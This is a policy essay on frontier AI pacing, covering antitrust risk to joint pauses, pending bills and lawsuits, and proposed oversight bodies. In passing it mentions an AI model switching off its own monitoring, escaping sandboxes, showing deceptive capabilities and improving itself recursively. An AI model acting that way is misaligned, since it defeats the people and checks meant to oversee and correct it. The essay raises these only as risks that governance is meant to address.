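Spending plans may be better evidence of what companies expect. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and it would have to pay for much of the computing power even if it agreed not to use it. Each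 new contract therefore makes restraint more expensive, which lowers the payoff of 3 that a developer gets in the table when everyone is careful.

Some of that computing power will go to serving customers or to safety research, which won't necessarily speed up frontier development. But a developer that expected a binding limit soon would have reason to sign shorter or cancellable contracts, and the filing suggests that Anthropic wasn't counting on such a limit.

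### What a fair comparison would need

It is hard to tell whether any of these steps worked, because we don't know what the companies would have done without them. The leaders of the main American developers endorsed pacing on the same day, and six companies signed the accord together 17 days later, all in response to the same security failures and political pressure. The companies also chose to sign, so the selection problem in the studies of Responsible Care applies here too.

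Microsoft and Amazon went to the lunch and didn't sign, but they are a poor comparison group because both belong to the Forum and have invested heavily in companies that did sign, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. If the accord changed how OpenAI released its models, it would also change what Microsoft sold. Chinese developers are less influenced by the accord, but they differ in so many other ways that a comparison would be of little use.

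Better data could help measure the effect of outside auditors. Suppose that companies with auditors go from taking 30 days between training a model and releasing it to taking 50, while companies without auditors go from 30 to 45. Under the method Hausman used for reactors, only 5 of the 20 extra days of testing would be attributed to the auditors, because companies without them also added 15. This calculation would need the dates on which each company finished training and released its models, along with a record of the releases it delayed and why. Measuring pacing would also require regular scores for unreleased models on the same tests, and the computing power each company used to train them.

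It would also help researchers if companies started at different times. Anthropic's evaluators began about a month before OpenAI's, but that gap is too short to be useful because a model takes months to develop. The accord's common deadline of 31 December will make the problem worse by bringing in the remaining companies together.

The most promising source is METR's exercise of February and March 2026, because it collected private information on the pace of progress before the chief executives promised anything. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. A second round would show whether the same companies had slowed down after September. Including developers that had made no promises would begin to show why.

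## Competition law: what developers may agree on

AI developers have taken some steps together, but none limits how fast they advance, and competition law may be one reason. If rivals agree to hold back a product, customers can sue them for damages and a court can order them to end the agreement. A developer avoids this risk if it keeps racing or slows down alone, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American rule, covers only agreements.

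Even a modest legal cost can make developers less willing to choose care in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, joint care has a payoff of 3, and a developer has to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will choose care before doing so itself. Suppose an agreement exposes each member to legal costs worth 0.5 on average. The payoff from joint care falls to 2.5, and a developer has to be more than two-thirds confident. If the legal costs reach 1, the agreement isn't worthwhile however much a developer trusts its rival.

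Plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case collect three times their losses. Suppose AI companies agree to slow progress for a year, and this makes the $20-a-month chatbot subscriptions of 50 million people worth 5 per cent less. The subscribers lose $600 million, so the award is $1.8 billion, all of which they can collect from any one of the companies. If the companies put their chance of losing at one in five, their expected damages are $360 million. That is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so damages alone might not deter a company that feared a catastrophe. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also counts the years of litigation, follow-on class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal enforcers choose not to.

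### When safety is no defence

A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants must then show that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

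An agreement to limit output is usually illegal per se, and a joint pause looks like one, since its members promise not to develop or release products. Felstead quotes a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, on how likely such limits are to harm competition. The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason in that case, because the limits concerned televised college football and a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still struck the limits down. AI developers would struggle even to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since each can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

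An agreement to pause might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended a rule that stopped its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. AI developers make a similar argument about racing. The Supreme Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition improves safety as well as price, and that judges could not decide otherwise for a particular industry. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

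A developer's lawyers would be taking a large risk if they relied on a court to be more lenient towards AI. Felstead sees some chance of this, because an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the AI case differs mainly in scale.

### From incident reports to a pause

Most safety cooperation is very different from the conduct at issue in these rulings. The table ranks the main forms of cooperation by legal risk. It draws on Felstead's analysis of pauses and on the list of useful forms of cooperation in Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

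| What developers do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone whether to pause | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Share safety research and incident reports | Low | Members learn more and still compete |
| Test one another's models or pool computing power for tests | Low to moderate | Access to unreleased models can reveal commercial plans |
| Write common safety standards | Moderate | A standard can shut out rivals |
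| Sign separate contracts with one auditor that can trigger pauses | High | One company's failed test reduces another's output |
| Agree directly to pause or limit their pace | Very high | A court may treat it as an output limit |

A project's details can move it up or down this table. For example, a report that a model learned to switch off its own monitoring would help every developer. If the report also included plans to release the model in March at half the current price, it would help them coordinate their launches too. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have done this because they feared regulators.

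Standards carry more risk because companies can write them to suit themselves. In the 1980s, steel producers packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading producer from liability.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed design for a pause. Under their design, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. A version in which each company decides for itself whether to pause is fairly safe legally, but any company can ignore it. Felstead points out that the measures that would make companies keep to a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for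 those that break it, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

Meetings and shared research are legally the safest forms of cooperation, but in the game models they do little to change the payoff for rushing. Penalties do change it, but they also make the agreement easier to challenge under competition law. Incentives to join raise the same problem. A body could reserve computing power or large customers for its members, but a joint refusal to deal with outsiders is a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn outright.

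### When carmakers held back cleaner cars

Regulators have accused competitors of using technical cooperation to delay a technology that would have protected the public. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over an agreement on pollution controls. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share patents on these controls without charging one another, which seems similar to the safety cooperation that AI developers want. According to the government, they used the arrangement to prevent any of them from getting ahead by selling cleaner cars, and agreed to introduce new devices only on dates that suited them all.

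In 1964 the carmakers said they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement for controls on the 1966 models, and the carmakers were able to meet it. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the government's account was right. In the settlement, they promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and agreed to license their existing patents for free.

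The European case is firmer because the companies admitted taking part. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others wouldn't compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The decision was the Commission's first against a cartel that only limited technical development and didn't fix prices or divide markets.

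A pacing agreement would hold back the technology that creates the danger, whereas the carmakers held back technology that reduced it. But outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. Suppose three developers would test a new model for 60, 80 and 100 days. A rule that everyone must test for at least 80 days makes the least careful developer test for 20 more days. If the rule turns into an understanding that 80 days is enough, the most careful developer tests for 20 fewer, and total testing time is no higher than before. An industry body that set minimum standards would need a way to show that it wasn't also setting a maximum.

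The Commission objected to some of the carmakers' cooperation, but it told them that a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and shared software for dosing the fluid raised no concerns. AI developers could probably expect similar treatment for a shared test format.

### Routes that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss, which would reduce them from $1.8 billion to $600 million in the subscription example. Joint testing could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead proposes extending the act to restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if they have a time limit and a review.

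Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Alternatively, they can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, replies often take months. That may be too slow if researchers at one company have just found a flaw that also affects a rival's model. Customers and states can still sue even after a favourable reply.

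In 2000, the two agencies issued general guidelines that gave companies some reassurance by describing "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, and have since asked the public what should replace them.

The government could remove most of the problem by setting the limit itself. If a statute made developers stop at a certain capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, as Felstead notes. Courts also generally protect competitors that jointly ask the government for such a law. Government-led standards offer less protection. Officials can bring companies together and publish a test, but an agreement among the companies to release nothing that fails it could still be illegal.

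These routes cover much of what the Frontier Model Forum does. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. The routes don't cover the case at the bottom of the table, in which developers agree to slow down without a law requiring it.

### The lawsuit over the September declarations

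The declarations of 12 September led to a lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, which four subscribers filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, and they want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that slower progress makes those subscriptions worth less. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

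The complaint relies on no leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky, which could discourage other developers from raising the legal question openly.

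The plaintiffs still have to show there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough for such a case to proceed. The other leaders endorsed a goal in brief public replies that set no speed limit or starting date, so the weeks of private work may matter more as evidence. To collect damages, the plaintiffs must also show a loss. Developers kept releasing better models that autumn, so the companies' best defence may be that their declarations changed very little.

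The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling. The case hasn't stopped the companies from cooperating, since all four defendants signed the White House accord 11 days after the plaintiffs sued. But the accord doesn't include a promise to limit the pace of development, which would expose them most to antitrust liability.

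### The case for a narrow exemption

In July 2026, U.S. senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would let companies share information about six kinds of AI risk, including help with weapons, theft by hostile countries and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. They would first have to tell the Justice Department what the danger was and what they planned to restrict, but they wouldn't need its permission.

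An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June has similar wording but would send the notice to the FTC as well. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Google endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), but its statement praised the sharing of threat intelligence and standards without mentioning delays.

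The fullest case for the bill is in a Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal. They describe companies that want to let the government examine a new model for longer than the voluntary 30 days. Each would fall behind if it waited alone, and an agreement to wait together could be illegal. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that members had discussed how to detect distillation but not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. This testimony is good evidence that the law has limited some discussions between developers, though OpenAI's weeks of work with its rivals suggest that it hasn't prevented all of them.

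The paper's main precedent is cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about attacks. Companies remained unsure, and Congress exempted this sharing the following year. The precedent is a close parallel for sharing information about AI risks but a weaker one for a joint pause, because the 2015 law did not let companies agree to withhold their products.

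The Senate bill might also protect a pause less than developers hope. The exemption would be a defence, so a company could use it only after being sued, and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A pause that also saved the companies billions in training costs could fail that test. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful outsider take the lead. The notices would stay secret, which would protect sensitive details but prevent customers and excluded rivals from seeing what the companies had agreed.

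### Is guidance enough?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed adding a formal exemption to the statute but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent warned that companies have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another expected that a statute would soon be out of date, whereas the agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The Chamber published only a selection of anonymous answers and gave no count, so the answers are better evidence of the range of expert arguments than of how common each view is.

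Guidance would probably be enough for incident reports and shared tests, which are likely to be legal already. It would do less for a pause, because the agencies can say whom they intend to sue but can't bind private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*. One panellist also thought that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, only Congress or the Supreme Court could change that.

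### Who would gain from slowing down?

Critics suspect that an exemption would mainly protect the companies asking for it. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the existing ones stop competing with each other. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

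A pacing agreement alone would help outsiders. Suppose the leaders are 12 months ahead of an outsider and advance at half speed for a year. If the outsider continues at full speed, the gap shrinks to six months. The leaders keep their position only if something also slows the outsider down, such as a licence or a set of tests that only large companies can afford. Ferguson's objection is therefore strongest against the combination he describes. But a body that wanted to stop outsiders from undoing its members' restraint would need something like that combination, so the objection will be hard to avoid.

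The leaders could also gain from slowing down together. Their customers would have few better models to switch to, and each company could spend less on training its next model, though long-term computing contracts would limit the savings. The smog case shows why enforcers would worry. California discovered that cleaner cars were possible sooner because suppliers outside the arrangement had built the devices. An exemption would look less like protection for incumbents if it left outsiders free to compete and someone other than the members decided when a pause should end.

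### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. That reasoning would be hard to reconcile with the Professional Engineers ruling. The Commission might still not welcome a pause in AI. In September 2026 the EU's top competition enforcer said that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

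The UK has a similar rule and exception. Its competition authority published guidance in 2023 that lets companies count a climate agreement's benefits to all British consumers, not just their own customers. The guidance doesn't cover AI safety, but the same approach would suit it, because an AI disaster could hurt people who never used the technology. Plaintiffs in the EU and the UK generally recover only what they lost, though regulators can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An American exemption would not protect developers from either regulator, so they would have to justify a pacing agreement separately in each jurisdiction where it affected customers.

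## The bodies now proposed for frontier AI

Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by creating a coordinating body in law and requiring developers to obey it. Several proposals from 2026 would do something like this. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had earlier described a scheme that developers could adopt by themselves. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, argued in Lawfare in April for a compulsory self-regulatory organisation, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in July. Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and principles for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

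| | Coordinated pausing | Thomas's organisation | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Companies above set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending | Nobody at first; later, companies that release frontier models in the US | Frontier developers |
| Who pays | Presumably the developers | Members, through fees | Probably the industry | Presumably taxpayers |
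| What it can see | Results of safety tests | Test results and audits | Models, up to 30 days before release | Models from the start of training, and daily work inside companies |
| What it can forbid | Work related to a model that failed | Releases that break its rules | Eventually, US release of untested models | Training runs and releases |
| What it can do to a violator | Anything from public criticism to legal penalties | Fine it, suspend its model or close it down | Eventually, keep its model off the US market | Block its model |
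| Who supervises | Nobody, an auditor or a regulator | A new federal agency | A federal agency | The government runs it directly |

### From a failed test to resumed work

Under coordinated pausing, when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every participating developer halts related work. That may mean holding back a release or stopping further training. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and the developers resume only when the precautions meet an agreed safety threshold.

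Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it. They could sign an agreement with one another. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

The scheme mainly raises the payoff for taking care while a rival rushes, which is 0 in the original table. Suppose a developer is two months ahead and needs three months to make a dangerous model safe. If it stops alone, it ends up a month behind. If its rival must also stop on reaching the same capability, the rival catches up but can't overtake it.

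The leader still loses its two months, so it has some reason to test less rigorously or hide a failure. In the voluntary version, the payoff for rushing alone stays at 4. A shared auditor or a legal duty would make failures harder to hide.

### Membership as a condition of doing business

Thomas and Hassabis both model their proposed bodies on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms must be members of FINRA, so a firm that loses its membership can no longer operate as a broker. FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

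Industry fees cover FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. It must also approve major changes to FINRA's rules, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

In Thomas's version for AI, a new federal agency would take the SEC's role and the Frontier Model Forum would take FINRA's. Every member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public powers to a private body.

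Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further tests and, if the results were inadequate, fix the model or hold it back. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

Such penalties lower both payoffs from rushing, the 4 and the 1, and no large developer can avoid them by resigning. But in this example they apply to releases, so a developer could comply and still race internally, using each unreleased model to help build the next. Thomas also suggests making companies spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. That would affect more of what companies do internally, although the companies in Gan's model responded to a similar requirement by racing faster.

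### FINRA's record

Some brokers still commit misconduct despite compulsory membership. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used FINRA's published disciplinary records to study everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found work at other firms, particularly firms whose staff already had worse records.

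These figures count against Thomas's claim that, because all laboratories would have to meet the same standard, none would be at a disadvantage. Brokers all had the same rulebook, and some firms still seem to have specialised in misconduct. Many repeat offenders kept working even though FINRA could bar them. However, the figures don't measure FINRA's effect, because nobody knows how advisers would have behaved without it.

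An AI body would find it even harder to expel a member. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so customers can easily replace one that it bars. Thomas expects an AI organisation to have perhaps a dozen members, and barring one could shut down a service that millions of people and businesses use every day. Members would know this, so the body would have to rely mostly on fines and on suspending individual models.

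FINRA's predecessor also failed to stop its own members from keeping prices high. In the early 1990s it ran the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz reported in 1994 that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths. That kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid $125 more than if the gap had been 12.5 cents. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public.

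Thomas sees such scandals as an advantage because a new organisation can learn from them. One lesson from the Nasdaq case seems to be that it should publish data, since two academics found the pattern in price records and the body's own inspectors had not stopped it.

### Thirty days before release

Hassabis's body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). Companies would take part voluntarily until the process was shown to work, and would then have to take part to release models in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

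The White House accord in September did not create such a body, though the White House was considering making its terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

While Hassabis's scheme remained voluntary, shared tests would make care easier, which raises the payoff of 3, but a developer that skipped them could still release its model up to 30 days sooner. Once testing became compulsory, a developer that skipped it would lose the American market, so the payoff of 4 would fall sharply. Even then, the scheme would do little to slow the race. If a company releases a model every two months and each must wait 30 days, every model comes out a month later, but the company still releases one every two months.

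### Limits on training and self-improvement

Amodei's September plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. To limit the pace, he preferred checkpoints tied to what a model can do, as Parekh (2026) explains in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. For example, a model that could escape from common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run AI, would need certified evidence that it was aligned, meaning it reliably did what people intended. Amodei thought limits on computing power would be easier for companies to get around than these checkpoints.

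*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the November plan, which relies on legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release, and a qualified agency would hold back models that reached set capability levels without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this combination close to a licence to train.

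Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a developer would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four successive models a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

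The limit slows developers most when AI is contributing most to its own development. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster than the previous one, which they can still use while they wait. A 90-day wait then sets them back 15 days, and a 14-day wait sets them back about two. If the new model doubles their speed, the same waits set them back 45 days and seven days.

Of the four designs, Amodei's would change the payoffs from racing inside a laboratory the most. An agency that can block a training run lowers the racing payoffs of 4 and 1 before the developer has anything to sell, and the waiting period makes a rusher's lead compound more slowly. Neither would slow progress from human researchers or more computing power unless a model reached one of the agency's thresholds.

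Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. It adopted a 14-day wait and postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to at least January. The company said it had used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

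In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would accept such a delay alone. But the wait Anthropic chose for itself is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. The difference roughly suggests how much more restraint companies might accept under a common rule, though a company that doubts Congress will pass a strict rule can recommend one without expecting to have to follow it.

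OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, 30 November. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman proposed no waiting period and did not say who would enforce the limits. Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation for the new Congress, but the president would have to sign it.

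### Who would control the body?

Critics doubt that a body close to the industry would restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors have influence because the government puts them in the bank and can impose severe fines. Karpf thinks that evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf expects that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one.

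Karpf also expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, which fits that prediction, though the delay to its next model is evidence against it. The November plan would partly address the main objection, because a government agency could block a model without the company's agreement.

Compulsory fees could solve the pay problem. A body with 500 staff earning $400,000 each would spend $200 million a year on salaries, about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Members also couldn't withhold their fees to punish the body for a critical report. Staff might still hope for a job at a company they inspect, so the body would need rules about how soon they could take one.

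The three specialists who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article include two former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They support the FINRA model in principle but compare industry funding to the credit ratings that companies paid for before the 2008 financial crisis, which helped destroy public trust. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

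Thomas replies that companies can capture any regulator and that they already shape AI policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least make them argue in public. Because the body would have only a dozen members, the supervising agency could watch each one closely, though Thomas concedes that such a small group would also concentrate power.

The Council on Foreign Relations piece proposes the stronger safeguard of having different people define "safe", build the tests and run them. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. This conflicts with Thomas's plan, in which members help to write the rules. Developers' expertise is useful in designing a test, but there is good reason to keep them from setting the pass mark, since most of the groups that Hurlstone and colleagues studied set their own targets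 too low.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes taking the decision away from experts entirely and giving it to a citizens' assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

A body that tested every leading model before release would also face a secrecy problem, because it would hold information very valuable to spies and some of its findings would be matters of national security. If intelligence agencies took control of it, the public and allied governments would have less reason to trust it. If it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

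Even an independent body can examine only what it has access to. Companies currently choose whether to give access, and they give it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Thomas's and Amodei's designs would legally require companies to give access, and Hassabis's would eventually make testing a condition of release.

The objection about measurement is harder to answer, because no law can supply a reliable test. Models soon score so highly on existing tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a system can change after it passes. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time and a developer submits five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 41 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. FINRA's procedure for quick rule changes would help a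 body replace an outdated test, but only once someone had devised a better one.

### How far members can slow down

All four designs could bind the main American developers, but a close competitor outside the body would still limit how far they could slow down. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from China and were still some months behind.

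Suppose members are seven months ahead of an outsider that keeps going at full speed. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up in seven months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in 14 months, by which time they have made seven months' worth of normal progress. At 80 per cent of full speed, it catches up in 35 months, and they have made 28 months' worth. In each case they gain seven extra months for safety work, so their lead determines how much time they can gain, whatever speed they choose.

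Amodei writes that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead is too short to provide that time, so members would have to accept falling behind, slow the outsider down, or persuade it to slow down too.

Amodei proposes to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by preventing smuggling, distillation and model theft. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three export-control bills that he supports. If such measures slowed the outsider by a fifth, members could gain about 14 extra months over three years and still end level with it.

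The lead may also provide more time than this arithmetic suggests, because an outsider that learns mainly by copying the leaders' models will find progress harder as it catches up. But the value of staying ahead is disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, and by how much, for the lead to become military dominance, and how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. If China responded by racing harder, export controls would delay it less than their direct effect on its chip supply suggests.

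### Open-weight models and new entrants

An industry body can order a member to switch off a model that customers reach over the internet, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Any test of a downloadable model therefore has to come before publication, and a developer abroad can publish without one. The United States could bar its cloud companies from offering untested models, but people could still run them on their own machines.

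If open-weight models remain some months behind the members' models, withholding a dangerous capability delays its spread by only those months. The delay can still be worthwhile if, for instance, a new model is good at finding software flaws and companies use the time to fix their systems. It is less useful against a danger that has no quick remedy.

New entrants could become outsiders even within the United States. Thomas would exempt companies below certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending, so that small firms can still enter the market. But suppose the threshold is $1 billion of spending and the cost of reaching a given capability halves every year. After three years, a company could spend $125 million to build a model as dangerous as one that originally cost $1 billion, without having to join. Amodei's capability thresholds avoid this problem if the agency knows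 which small companies to test.

Thomas doubts that the rules would keep new competitors out, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. Would-be competitors could also object to unfair rules during public consultations. The cost argument is convincing for a company trying to build the largest models, but less so for one that has found a cheaper method.

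### Bringing China in

An industry body could offer foreign developers shared safety research or access to customers, which might bring them into joint safety work, as in nuclear power. But a Chinese company would need its government's approval to accept a limit on its AI, and it would want to know that American companies were bound too.

Amodei therefore leaves this step to governments. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, and common testing before release is possible but hard to enforce. He thinks a limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War's SALT arms treaties, is at the edge of what is possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent misunderstandings but would not limit what either country does with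 AI.

The agreement that Amodei thinks most achievable would do little to slow the race, since a developer could give up biological weapons and still advance just as fast. A limit on self-improvement would slow it, but compliance would be much harder to check than it was under SALT. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is using a new model to serve customers or to design its successor. Each side would need inspectors inside the other's laboratories or a reliable way to monitor its chips. Without them, the monitoring lag could be too long for pacing to hold.
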